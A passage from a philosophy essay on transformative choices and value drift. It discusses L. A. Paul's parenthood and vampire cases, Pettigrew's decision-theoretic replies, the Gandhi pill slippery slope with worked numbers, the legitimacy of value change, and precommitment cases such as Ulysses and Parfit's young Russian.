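Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reject that premise. They imagine a funfair with a "Mystery Closet", which gives visitors an experience new to almost all of them. Thousands have tried it, all of them greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary can't know beforehand what the experience is like, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it. Likewise, most of us have never been tortured but rightly expect to hate it.

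Besides testimony, people can use observation and their own similar experiences as evidence. We can see that a dog racing around a beach is enjoying itself without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Someone who is revolted by anchovies and soy sauce should expect to dislike Vegemite, and a nursery teacher who loves looking after children has some evidence about parenthood. Sharadin (2015) similarly argues that reasonable expectations about an experience are enough for a rational choice.

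These replies seem right about the second premise. If Paul keeps it, she must also accept that almost every choice has the same problem. As Dougherty and colleagues point out, a first date has a small chance of leading to parenthood, so anyone deciding whether to go on one would have to put a value on being a parent.

Paul can still say that parents disagree far more than the closet's visitors do. She cites surveys in which parents with children at home are, on average, less satisfied with life than other people, although the findings are mixed. Suppose Sally has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because of such averages. Paul finds this bizarre because Sally is ignoring her own feelings. Dougherty and colleagues reply that Sally has simply learned something about whether a child would satisfy her.

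The surveys compare parents with different people who have no children, so Sally can't learn from them how the same person would have fared in each life. She also has reason to give more weight to parents who resemble her. But evidence like this can be too thin or confusing to support an exact probability. Dougherty and colleagues borrow an example from Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody can say precisely how likely it is that the next item will be toothpaste, and the difficulty has nothing to do with unfamiliar experiences.

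The vampires' testimony has the same weakness as advice from devoted parents, since the bite may have changed the vampires' preferences so that they delight in their new lives. Dougherty and colleagues accept that such changes raise a real problem, but treat it as a separate one that would remain even if we knew exactly what being a vampire was like.

### Does the feel of a life matter most?

The third premise is also open to doubt. In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017) object that people may not care mainly about how an outcome feels. Anne might want a child because she thinks raising one is worthwhile, or because John wants one.

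In *Transformative Decisions*, Reuter and Messerli (2018) model such choices by weighting the considerations involved. For example, a woman deciding whether to have a child gives a weight of 0.4 to what her partner wants, 0.35 to whether they can afford it and 0.25 to what it would feel like. For each consideration, she divides one point between the two options. Her partner very much wants a child, so having one gets the full point. Their finances favour neither option, so each gets half a point. Before she counts what it would feel like, having a child scores 0.4 + (0.35 × 0.5) = 0.575, and not having one scores 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. Even if the feeling counted entirely against having a child, not having one would score only 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425, so she can rank the options without knowing what parenthood is like.

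If her partner were undecided, however, the first two considerations would cancel out and the feel would settle the matter despite its modest weight. The model also limits in advance how much the feel can count, whereas Paul thinks it could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything else. A woman who develops severe postnatal depression, for example, may well find that the feel outweighs her partner's wishes.

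In *Rational transformative decision-making*, Villiger (2023) proposes that someone who wants a transformative outcome can try to control this danger by drawing on what they know from earlier decisions of the same kind. If the big changes they wanted before turned out well, they have some reason to expect that this one won't be terrible. That would help someone who has already emigrated and changed careers more than it would help a twenty-year-old.

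Reuter and Messerli also asked people how they would decide whether to have a child. Participants rated six considerations from 0 to 10, and three scored higher than what being a parent would feel like. Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021), in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, repeated the question with 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40 and found the same order of ratings.

| Consideration | Mean rating, Reuter and Messerli | Mean rating, Chituc and colleagues |
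|---|---|---|
| Discussing it with one's partner | 8.66 | 9.27 |
| Financial costs | 8.26 | 8.95 |
| Fit with life goals | 7.85 | 8.70 |
| What being a parent will feel like | 7.68 | 8.01 |
| Being happy to change as a person | 6.43 | 7.51 |
| Reading about the pros and cons | 5.45 | 6.96 |

Reuter and Messerli conclude that subjective value often plays only a minor role, but its rating of about 8 out of 10 is hardly minor. That rating is about 17% of the total for all six considerations in the first study and 16% in the second. Any six considerations with similar ratings would each get about a sixth of the total, and a longer list would lower the share further.

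Chituc and colleagues have another explanation for the ratings. People tend to give less weight to things they find hard to evaluate. Someone who knows nothing about diamonds will choose by size and ignore clarity, though they would care about clarity if they could judge it. People might likewise discount what parenthood would feel like because they know they can't judge it.

To test this, the researchers offered 100 participants an imaginary trip to a possible future, where they would spend 24 hours as the parent of their own child and then return to the present with vivid memories. 76% said they would go, and 91% of those said they would pay for it. The median price was $150, but a few very large offers, up to $10 million, raised the mean to $137,450. Interest was highest, at 96%, among people who wanted children but weren't sure, and was 47% among those certain they didn't want children.

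People do seem to care what parenthood is like, and most of those who would go gave this as their reason. But the payments were imaginary, and wanting to know something doesn't make it the central consideration. A day with the child would also show people other things, such as how tired they would be. Anne would face the same difficulty as her idealised adviser, because she would presumably judge parenthood while loving the child.

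### Probabilities for one's later values

Pettigrew has a more direct answer to Paul. As in his weighting of selves, Anne can assign probabilities to the ratings she might come to have, treating them like any other unknown fact about the world. In symbols, the value of an act *a* becomes

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* and *U*) × *U*(*a* and *s*),

where the sum now runs over each combination of a state of the world *s* and a utility function *U* that she might have.

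Suppose that 40% of the parents who most resemble Anne rate parenthood at 2 and 60% rate it at 4. If she has no other evidence, its expected value by those ratings is (0.4 × 2) + (0.6 × 4) = 3.2. She can calculate this without imagining what either group feels. Parenthood has the higher expected value if she expects to rate a life of travel at 3, but not if she expects to rate it at 3.5.

The answer depends on which parents resemble Anne. If she compares herself with parents who also loved travelling, perhaps 70% of them rate parenthood at 2, and the expected value drops to 2.6. Paul thinks nobody yet has evidence good enough to tailor such estimates to one person, but Anne can still use a range. If every reasonable estimate falls between 2.6 and 3.2, parenthood has a higher expected value than the alternative if she would rate the alternative at 2, and a lower one if she would rate it at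 4.

Better evidence won't settle the other half of the problem, which is how much Anne's later values should count. The 3.2 is an average of ratings by people who are already parents, and present Anne rates the settled life at 1. Even if she learned for certain that she would later rate it at 4, she would still have to decide this, whether by Pettigrew's weighting of selves or in some other way. Similarly, if all vampires rated their lives at 10, the expected value would be 10, but a human horrified by the prospect could accept that figure and still refuse.

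Pettigrew also tried to address this half in an earlier blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, where he suggested that the right utilities depend on what a person is valuing. For moral matters, such as a country's immigration policy, only present values count. For passing pleasures, such as a day at a water park, only the values at the time of the pleasure count. People care about having friendships and careers even when they aren't enjoying them at that moment, so for these he adds up the ratings from the present and every later time.

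His example is someone who can accept a dream job abroad that starts in twenty years, but only by giving up a friendship that will matter more and more to them over time. Suppose they have forty years ahead of them. For the first ten they would rate taking the job at 6 and keeping the friendship at 5, and for the remaining thirty they would rate them at 5 and 8. The job's total is (10 × 6) + (30 × 5) = 210 and the friendship's is (10 × 5) + (30 × 8) = 290, so they should turn the job down. If the change came only in the last five years, the job would have the higher total, 235 to 215.

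This formula handles some cases well. A human who might come to crave human blood can ignore how delicious it would taste, because attacking people is a moral matter. But the formula requires sorting values into kinds, and a change of values can alter the sorting. A meat-eater may consider dinner a passing pleasure, then become a vegetarian and consider it a moral matter. If the chooser sorts values using their present views, their present values have more influence than the formula suggests.

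### How well do people predict themselves?

Anne could also estimate the probabilities by predicting her own reactions. McCoy and Ullman, who approach the question from cognitive science, largely accept Paul's claim that people can't correctly predict how a transformative experience will change them. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, compared how well people forecast their feelings about transformative and ordinary experiences and found no systematic difference. This counts against the idea that transformative experiences are uniquely hard to predict, but it should reassure Anne only modestly, because people often misjudge how they will feel about ordinary events too.

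People also tend to underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, while others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. People tended to report more change over the past decade than people ten years younger predicted for the coming one. In one of the studies, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier perform now.

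Because the main comparisons were between different people, some of the gap could come from older people exaggerating how much they had changed. The researchers checked their personality results against a study that followed the same people over time, which makes such exaggeration less likely for personality. The results mostly concern ordinary ageing, and someone choosing whether to have a child may be more alert to change. Even so, if Anne feels sure that she would still put travel first as a mother, she should probably trust the experience of similar parents over that feeling.

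### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution, in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), is for Anne to base her choice on whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become. Anne can know this even though she can't know how good parenthood would feel. *Choosing to be changed* explains that on this view, which Paul calls choosing for revelation, Anne may rationally have a child if she values the discovery for its own sake, or stay childless if she would rather not find out.

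Paul's approach makes sense for someone deciding whether to try an exotic fruit. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, sees some truth in it for a narrow set of choices, such as trying a new taste in a safe setting where nothing else important is at stake. Parenthood is not safe in this way, and it also affects the child, who could reasonably object to a parent who had them mainly to see what being a parent was like.

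The solution also conflicts with Paul's point about swamping. Suppose Anne values the discovery at 2, but the experience could turn out to be worth −20. She can't ignore that possibility just because she has decided to focus on discovery. She could rule it out by looking at how other parents have fared, but then she would be relying on the kind of evidence Paul thought was inadequate.

Anne would discover something by having a child, by joining an army or by spending a year in solitary confinement, so the value of discovery alone cannot explain why she should consider the first and not the last. Reuter and Messerli found that people relied mainly on the value of discovery in the vampire case, but not when they considered parenthood or life under alien rule.

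### Choosing by commitment

Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, thinks Paul focuses on the wrong kind of transformation. In Paul's cases, something that happens after the choice, such as holding a newborn, changes the person. Chang doubts that these cases threaten ordinary theories of rational choice, partly because people can know beforehand what most experiences are like. She is more interested in cases where the choice itself changes the person. A Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to volunteer in a war zone may become a different sort of person by deciding to go, before she has treated anyone there.

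Chang argues that committing to an option can create a new reason to choose it. Most theories deny this, because it seems to let people justify anything. For example, a gangster could give himself a reason to shoot an enemy in the kneecaps just by deciding to. Chang answers that this power has limits. In her wider theory, commitments make a difference when a person's other reasons don't settle the matter, so the gangster can't use a commitment to override the reasons against shooting people.

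This could help Anne if she has learned all she can and neither life seems better. She can commit herself to becoming a parent instead of tossing a coin or waiting for more evidence, and that commitment gives her a new reason to make that life work. Many people settle such questions in roughly this way, and it doesn't require her to predict what she will feel.

But she could have committed to travelling instead, and Chang's account gives her no reason to make one commitment rather than the other. A commitment also can't guarantee that her later values will match it. Anne might commit to family life and, after two years with a child, want above all to leave. The commitment may still give her a reason to stay, though she would have to weigh it against how she and the child were faring.

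### What would make consent informed?

Patients can give informed consent to their first operation without knowing what the pain will be like, provided they understand what the surgeon will do and what is likely to follow. By the same standard, Anne doesn't need to have been a mother to make an informed choice about becoming one.

She does need to know that her values might change. A police recruit, for example, may understand the pay, the hours and the dangers, but if nobody has told him that officers nearly always come to value conformity more, he hasn't knowingly accepted that change. Being happy with it later wouldn't make his original consent informed.

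Likewise, a warning of "possible changes in behaviour" is not enough for a patient starting a medicine that can cause compulsive gambling. He needs to know that he might come to want to gamble, roughly how often this happens, whether the craving goes away if he stops taking the medicine, and whether he would still see it as a problem. If he might not, he can't count on himself to stop, and he may want to ask someone else to watch for the signs.

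Reports from people who have already changed are useful if the chooser knows how to interpret them. A would-be vampire should ask whether anyone regretted the bite and whether those who did were free to say so. She should also ask what the happy vampires used to care about and whether they still care about it. The neighbour's story is less reassuring given that she was a vegetarian before someone bit her against her will.

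How much a person needs to know also depends on whether they can turn back. Someone can take a three-month posting abroad knowing little about what it will be like, because they can come home. Before an irreversible change, they should at least know which of the things they value now they might stop valuing, and have considered whether they could accept that loss. Anne can do this without imagining motherhood. She knows what travelling means to her, and she can ask mothers who once felt the same whether they miss it.

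## Value drift and legitimate change

Anne could also come to prefer a settled life without ever deciding on one. She might take a better job with less holiday, get a dog, and cancel a trip because the dog is ill. Ten years later, she might find that she no longer wants to travel. This is value drift, a gradual change in a person's values that they never chose in any single decision.

### Opting, converting and drifting

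Ullmann-Margalit distinguished drifting from two other ways of becoming a different person. One is *opting*, in which someone faces a choice that will transform their beliefs and desires, that they can't take back, and that they recognise as both real and momentous. Her examples include King Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved. The rejected option stays with the person as a "shadow presence", and they may judge the success of their life against it.

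Someone who is *converting* also knows their life is about to change, but doesn't feel they have any alternative. Afterwards, they usually think their old life was wrong. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was converting when he went to live as a peasant. Changing one's official religion needn't be a conversion in this sense. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler, who were born Jewish, became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers.

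People who are *drifting* know they are making decisions but don't realise that any of them is big. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that small commitments can lock someone into a career or marriage "without his ever having made a definite decision about it". Value drift can involve even fewer decisions. The left-wing student who absorbs his neighbours' outlook may make no relevant decision after signing the lease.

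Drifting can look a lot like caution. Ullmann-Margalit thinks it is reasonable to break a big decision into small, reversible steps where possible. For example, an academic offered a job abroad might teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year, and only then decide. A drifter could take the same steps without realising where they might lead.

Even the careful academic has a problem, because the steps may change the person who evaluates them. Ullmann-Margalit expects that the final decision probably won't seem big after the trial year. That could be because the academic has learned what living there is like, or because she has already stopped caring about what she would give up.

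### One pill at a time

Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, but he might accept a weaker one. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines Gandhi being offered a million dollars to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1%. Gandhi accepts because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could save lives by giving the money to charity. He then gets the same offer again.

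Suppose the original Gandhi would be willing to take five pills and no more. The person who decides about the sixth pill is a slightly different Gandhi, with 95% of the original reluctance, and he doesn't mind going down to 90%. If every Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous than he already is, he will keep taking pills until he is killing everyone in sight. Yet it seems odd to refuse even the first pill, which would hardly change what he does. (Alexander's own solution is for Gandhi to commit himself beforehand to a stopping point.)

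Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose there are twenty pills and each one pays 11. If Gandhi stops after *n* pills, he will do *n*² units of harm, so the early pills add little harm and the later ones add a lot. How much this matters to him depends on his concern for other people, which starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 with each pill. A Gandhi who has taken *k* pills therefore values stopping at *n* pills at

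11*n* − (1 − 0.05*k*) × *n*².

The table shows what he thinks of the next pill at several points along the way.

| Pills taken | Concern | Extra harm from next pill | Cost by his current values | Where he would now like to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 11 | 8.25 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 21 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 31 | 7.75 | 20 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 39 | 1.95 | 20 |

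By his current values, Gandhi never loses more than 10.5 by taking the next pill, and it always pays 11. If he looks only one pill ahead each time, he will take all twenty. Planning to stop at his preferred point won't prevent this, because that point moves as he approaches it.

The whole chain is worth 220 − 400 = −180 by the first Gandhi's values. He would prefer to stop after five or six pills, since stopping at either point is worth 30 to him. But after taking ten, he would value all twenty at 220 − (0.5 × 400) = 20, so he would already prefer the whole chain to never having started.

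So even if someone approves of each step when taking it, it doesn't follow that they would have approved of the whole change at the start. This is a difficulty for Macintosh's condition that people may keep values they reached through changes that never worked against the values they held at the time. Each of the twenty pills meets that condition when checked separately.

### What foresight changes

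The result is much better if every Gandhi can predict what the later ones will do. We can work backwards. A Gandhi who has taken fourteen or more pills will go on to twenty. At thirteen pills, his concern is 0.35. He stops there because stopping is worth 143 − (0.35 × 169) = 83.85, while going on to twenty is worth 220 − (0.35 × 400) = 80.

Knowing this, a Gandhi who has taken eleven or twelve pills will continue to thirteen. At ten, he compares 60 for stopping with 58.5 for continuing to thirteen, and stops. At eight or nine, he would continue to ten. At seven, stopping is worth 45.15 and continuing to ten is worth 45, so he stops. He would prefer to take just one more pill, but he can see that after taking it he would continue to ten.

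Every Gandhi before this point prefers to continue to seven, so the chain stops there. The first Gandhi values that outcome at 77 − 49 = 28, only 2 less than his favourite. In this example, nearly all the damage comes from looking only one step ahead, which is roughly what Ullmann-Margalit's drifters do.

The numbers don't show that drift is bad in general. Suppose a man who despises foreigners moves to a street where many of them live. He enjoys each friendly chat, and each one slightly reduces his contempt. Judged by his original values, the change after ten years is a disaster, and he would have been horrified to foresee it, but hardly anyone would want to stop it. In both cases, nobody approved of the whole change in advance, so we need to know something else about a change to decide whether it was acceptable.

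### How far do people really drift?

Real changes in values seem to be slower and less complete than Gandhi's. Psychologists often use Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten broad values in a circle. Neighboring values, such as conformity and tradition, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as conformity and self-direction, tend to conflict. In *The Structure of Value Change* (2009), Bardi, Lee and colleagues followed people over time in four studies and found that changes in values had the same structure. When one value became more important to someone, conflicting values tended to become less important. In one of the studies, people whose lives had changed more also changed more in their values.

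People also choose lives that suit the values they already have. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (2014), tried to separate this self-selection from socialization, in which people gradually take on values that suit their new surroundings. They followed new police recruits, psychology and business students, and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already fitted their new lives near the beginning. Socialization was more evident when more of a person's life had changed, mainly among the migrants.

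The researchers had expected something like this, because people can often pursue an old value in another part of their lives. A police officer who values self-direction can pursue it through hobbies, or find a job designing training programmes. Someone who has moved to a new country, with a different language and different friends, may have fewer ways to do this.

These findings make one of our examples less realistic. Pettigrew cites this research to support his story about the police recruit, but the real recruits tended to arrive with suitable values. The study gives less support to the idea that police work would transform someone who arrived without them. However, it followed the recruits only through a training course, and twenty years in the job might change their values more. The first measurements also came shortly after each transition began, so they could have missed some very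 early socialization.

There is less evidence about Anne's case. Sociotype's *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime*, a popular summary, reports a 2018 study by Lönnqvist and colleagues in which mothers' values shifted towards conservation, which in Schwartz's theory covers security, conformity and tradition. Those values conflict with the stimulation Anne gets from travelling, so the finding fits what she expects. The summary also says that people shift towards self-direction and stimulation when they go to college, but that this shift tends to fade afterwards.

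Age matters too. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (2022) followed people for twelve years and found that values changed mainly in young adults and not at all in the oldest generation. If that holds for Fernando, he has less reason to fear losing interest in charity once he retires.

Averages like these can hide people who change in opposite directions, and a questionnaire about ten broad values could easily miss a new desire for one particular child to flourish. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports newer research in which detailed measures revealed much more about a person's stage of life than broad ones did. The evidence therefore suggests that most adults' broad values won't drift very far, but what they care about most from day to day could still change a lot.

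### Daniel, Elsa and the love of jazz

People can change in better or worse ways, whether they change a little or a lot. The researcher Nora Ammann compares two people who both come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert a friend has taken him to, but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and eventually loves the music as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it, and she comes to love it too.

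Loving jazz isn't wrong, so any objection to what happened to Elsa must be to how it happened. Ammann calls this a question of legitimacy, by analogy with political philosophy, where people can ask whether a government came to power properly without asking whether its policies are good. She suggests that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more able they are to slow, stop or redirect it. She offers this as a starting point, and thinks education and parenting would be good tests of it.

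Daniel is a clear example of what Callard calls aspiration, and his efforts raise a puzzle. If he already values jazz, he doesn't need to acquire the value. If he doesn't, it is hard to see why he should sit through another concert. He could go just to please his friend, but then any music she liked would do, and he would have no reason to continue if she lost interest.

Callard answers that aspirants act on *proleptic* reasons, which are based on a partial grasp of something they can't yet fully appreciate. Daniel may need his friend's company to get him through the early concerts, but he would feel he had failed if he enjoyed the company and never came to appreciate the music. He knows that his present reasons for listening aren't the best ones, and he listens partly to find out what the better ones are.

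This also helps with a dilemma about shaping one's own values. If Daniel's love of jazz follows from what he already values, it isn't really a new value. If it doesn't follow, it seems to happen to him rather than be something he does. Callard thinks the dilemma wrongly assumes that the earlier self must supply the standard. On her account, the earlier Daniel looks up to the later one, and his attempts to listen succeed or fail by the standards of someone who can hear what is good in the music.

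But Callard's account doesn't tell Daniel whether the value he is trying to grasp is real. A cult's new recruits may also feel that they are missing something profound and look up to the members they hope to become. Callard could say that the recruits only think they grasp something of value. That seems right, but they may not be able to tell.

### Being free to stop

Gandhi's chain of pills is a problem for Ammann's proposal. He chooses every pill without being forced or deceived, and he can stop whenever he likes. He never does, because the pills gradually remove his reason for stopping. So being able to change course isn't much protection if the process takes away the wish to do so.

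We can't simply require that the wish to stop survive, however, because Daniel's boredom would have been his reason to give up on jazz, and it disappears as he learns to listen. The more important difference seems to be that Daniel's process responds to what jazz is like. If there had been nothing in it for him, he could have found that out over weeks of listening. The pills make Gandhi more willing to kill whether or not killing is wrong.

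Admittedly, people often grow fond of music just by hearing it a lot. If Daniel would have come to love anything he played every day for six weeks, we can learn little about jazz from his love of it. But he would still have a much better claim than Gandhi to have learned something.

Parenthood shows that reversibility can't be a strict requirement. Once Anne has a child, she can't stop being its mother if she dislikes how she is changing, but this hardly makes all parental love illegitimate. One reader put a similar point to Ammann, that a person might have good reason to cross a hanging bridge even if it is dangerous to stop halfway. Reversibility is still a useful safeguard, particularly when someone isn't sure what is causing the change.

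### Education, conversion and brainwashing

Young children don't choose to go to school, can't judge what their teachers are doing to them, and can't later undo it. At first, then, their education does poorly by Ammann's standard. Yet teaching a child to care about fairness seems very different from what the cult does to Elsa. One reason is that good teachers give their pupils the means to disagree with them. A girl who learns to weigh evidence can use that skill to question her history textbook. A cult has to discourage such questioning because it has already decided what its members will think.

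Not every change during an education results from learning, though. Bardi and colleagues describe research by Guimond comparing engineering students with students of social science and art. The groups began with similar attitudes to criminals, but the engineering students came to favour harsher treatment as their studies went on. Studying engineering gives nobody a reason to treat criminals more harshly, so they probably picked up these attitudes from the people around them. No one need have manipulated them, and they were free to leave, but the change was ordinary drift because it had no connection to reasons.

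Religious conversion is harder to judge. The biblical Saul, who persecuted Christians until he had a vision on the road to Damascus, didn't weigh his options before converting. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* argues that whether someone can justify a conversion depends partly on the mechanism behind it. Saul was responding to very good evidence if his vision was a genuine revelation, but to none if it was sunstroke, though he might have felt just as certain.

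People who feel they have no choice but to change their values may still be responding to reasons. Someone might read about how farms treat pigs and find that they can't go on eating pork because of what they have learned. Ullmann-Margalit thinks converts typically change because of causes and motives, not reasons, but their feeling of having no choice doesn't show this. If we required a legitimate change to feel like a free choice between attractive options, we would exclude some of the people who respond to reasons best.

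*The Desire Machine* discusses the view that changes of desire are rational when they make a person's desires more coherent, and raises two objections. One is that an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of the desires they had at five, yet growing up isn't irrational. The other is that a new desire can fit well with bad ones, as Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia did. A test that compared each stage only with the one before it could allow for growing up, but it could also allow Gandhi to take each pill in turn.

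The paper concludes that some things are worth wanting for a particular person and others aren't, whatever that person wants. This would explain what is wrong with Gandhi's final desires. But it can't replace a test of the process of change, because Elsa's love of jazz could be as fitting for her as Daniel's is for him.

Brainwashing fails every test we have considered, but a good result can make people hesitate to condemn it. Ammann considers a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful. Her standard rules out pressing it unless everyone affected can back out, and she accepts that this would prevent some good changes. That is a serious loss if the alternative is war. Someone could reasonably press the button in an emergency and still think they had wronged the people they changed.

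Many cases fall in between. Ammann also describes Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz because a video site keeps recommending it. Finley could stop watching, and the music might really be good, but the site recommends videos partly to earn money and may encourage compulsive viewing. It helps to ask whether the site would have suggested something else if Finley had found the music disappointing. If so, it was responding to Finley's taste to some extent. If it would have kept pushing jazz until Finley gave in, it was closer to the cult.

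The same question separates Anne's summer with her niece from the months of pressure from her relatives. The summer could have taught her that she finds small children dull, and she would then have gone home still wanting to travel. Her relatives would have kept up the pressure whatever she had discovered. If only the job and the dog changed her, nobody has wronged her, but she shouldn't assume she learned anything about what is worth wanting. A month abroad might show her whether she has stopped enjoying travel or has only got out of the habit.

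## Binding a later self

Scott Alexander advises Gandhi to commit to a stopping point before taking any pills. Suppose Gandhi asks a friend to lock the pills away after the fifth. This is precommitment, an act that restricts what a later self can choose. But after five pills, Gandhi would like two more, and he might ask what right his earlier self had to decide for him.

The best-known case is in the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The same captain gives both orders, and the order to release him comes later.

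### Five minutes on social media

Pettigrew's social-media example is less dramatic but easier to analyse. At 1pm he is deciding whether to log on, and there are three possible outcomes: he spends five minutes online, he spends thirty, or he doesn't log on at all. With invented ratings, his preferences look like this:

| | Five minutes | Thirty minutes | Not logging on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before logging on | 3 | 1 | 2 |
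| While online | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| After logging off | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If he logs on intending to stay five minutes and then does what he wants at 1:05, he will stay for thirty. He will have done what he most wanted at each point but still ended up with the outcome he rated lowest at the start.

One way to avoid this is *sophisticated choice*, or planning around what the later self will do, as Gandhi did when he stopped at seven pills. Pettigrew knows that if he logs on, he will stay on for thirty minutes, which he now values at 1, so he stays off, which he values at 2. The drawback is that he never gets his five minutes.

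He could instead install an app at 12:59 that logs him off after five minutes. If the app's drawbacks total less than 1 on the same scale, he does better using it than staying off. But it will also log him off on the day a friend needs him. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, lists many such precautions, including not keeping sleeping pills in the house. They all remove good uses of an option along with the bad ones. The app may also reduce his autonomy. Pettigrew notes that many philosophers think people become less autonomous when they lose options they would have chosen. The app takes some autonomy from the self at 1:05 if autonomy belongs to each self separately, but if it belongs to the whole person, he may be directing his own life.

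In *Ulysses' will*, Paglieri counts such external constraints as self-control but not as willpower. *Resolute choice* comes closer to willpower. At 1pm, Pettigrew plans to log on and leave after five minutes, and at 1:05 he follows the plan. He gets the outcome worth 3 without paying for an app, but he has to leave when he would rather stay, and it isn't obvious why the plan should bind him.

Pettigrew objects that resolute choice would also forbid people from ever changing their minds. As soon as someone could choose a plan for their whole life, they would pick the one that best suited their preferences at that time and then have to follow it for good. Someone who made such a plan at twenty could never rationally act on a preference they formed at forty. He doesn't see why the "dead hand of the past" should constrain people so much.

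One reply is to require people to keep a plan only if they will consider it best at every stage. That rule is too weak, because no plan in the example meets that condition. A more promising rule would require people to keep a plan through a brief change of mind if they expect to agree with it again afterwards. This would get Pettigrew offline without binding a forty-year-old to a plan they made at twenty. But it assumes that a brief preference should count for less than a lasting one.

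### Why side against the tempted self?

One reason is that a tempted person may still care about the things the plan protects. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, writes about people with cyclic preferences, but part of her argument applies here. She thinks people form a preference between options by weighing many considerations, and that they can do this badly, so the preference misrepresents what they care about. At 1:05, Pettigrew may care about his afternoon's work as much as ever but not be thinking about it. If so, logging off serves a concern he has now, not only one he had when he made the plan.

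The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a similar case, in which someone always plans to save for retirement but spends the money on a small treat whenever the time to save comes. She wants a decent retirement throughout, so we can say that her choices serve her badly. The entry sets aside people who have changed so much that they have no such continuing concerns. For them, inconsistent choices may be inevitable.

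Another reason is that the selves before and after the temptation outnumber the tempted self. On Pettigrew's weighted average, five minutes scores higher than thirty if those selves together have more than a third of the weight.

Schelling questions how much later agreement can prove. He recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a red-hot iron. Ahab knows what will happen if they leave the wound alone, but he begs them not to burn it. Later he bears them no grudge. Schelling at first thought the case was easy, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors. Then he imagined learning, just after thanking them, that his other leg needed the same treatment. He might want to take back his thanks for fear that they would burn that leg too.

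The man who gives thanks is no longer in pain, so he may be no better a judge than the man who begged. Schelling concludes that he can't tell whether an hour of such agony is worse than death. He still sides with the Ahab who wants to live, but he admits that he is taking sides rather than comparing the two selves' interests. He adds that he writes about getting out of bed only when he is awake, so nobody speaks for the self who wants to stay in bed.

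According to Schelling, Jon Elster suggested that the authentic self is usually the one that plans ahead to restrain the other, since the other thinks only of the moment. This test works for the phone and the retirement savings. But a girl with anorexia may plan very carefully to stop herself from eating, and a friend who cared about her wouldn't help her do it. We also need to know whether the plan serves things she will still care about when she is well.

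### Parfit's young Russian

When preferences change permanently, there may be no later self who is glad of the restriction. Suppose that before having a child, Anne pays for a year of solo travel starting on the child's first birthday, and arranges to lose all her savings if she cancels. She does this so that she will go even if motherhood makes her want to stay home. When the birthday comes, she hates the idea of leaving, and she will go on hating it.

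The earlier self has a stronger case in Parfit's example from *Reasons and Persons*. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

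The young man foresaw this request, regarded it as corruption, and did everything he could to guard against it. His wife may feel that she owes her loyalty to the man she married. But the middle-aged man is the one who will lose the estates. Unlike Ulysses when he heard the Sirens' song, he has nothing clouding his judgement, and he may have learned something about land or politics since he was young.

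Parfit thinks that a person of sound mind can normally release someone from a promise made to him, whatever the promise says. He compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order not to attack. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. So the wife can consistently refuse her husband only if she thinks she made her promise to someone else, an earlier self who no longer exists and so can't release her. Parfit finds it natural to think this way when the connectedness between the two selves is weak enough.

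Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the same reasoning undermines the document, because Parfit's view implies that one self can't bind another by a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man has signed away somebody else's inheritance, and if he is the same self, he can release his wife from her promise. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over twenty years, which should weaken her tie to the promise. And she made the promise to the whole man, not only to the socialist in him, and much of him remains.

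Parfit could answer that property belongs to a person over a whole life, while the power to release someone from a promise belongs to a particular self. But he would need a reason for treating the two differently, and his answer would let young selves dispose of their older selves' property while leaving the older selves no way to object.

Concern for the peasants also makes it easy to side with the young man. Imagine a young reactionary who signs a document that stops him from ever giving his land away, and whose wife promises to hold him to it. In middle age he becomes a socialist. The two cases have the same structure, but few of us would want this wife to keep her promise.

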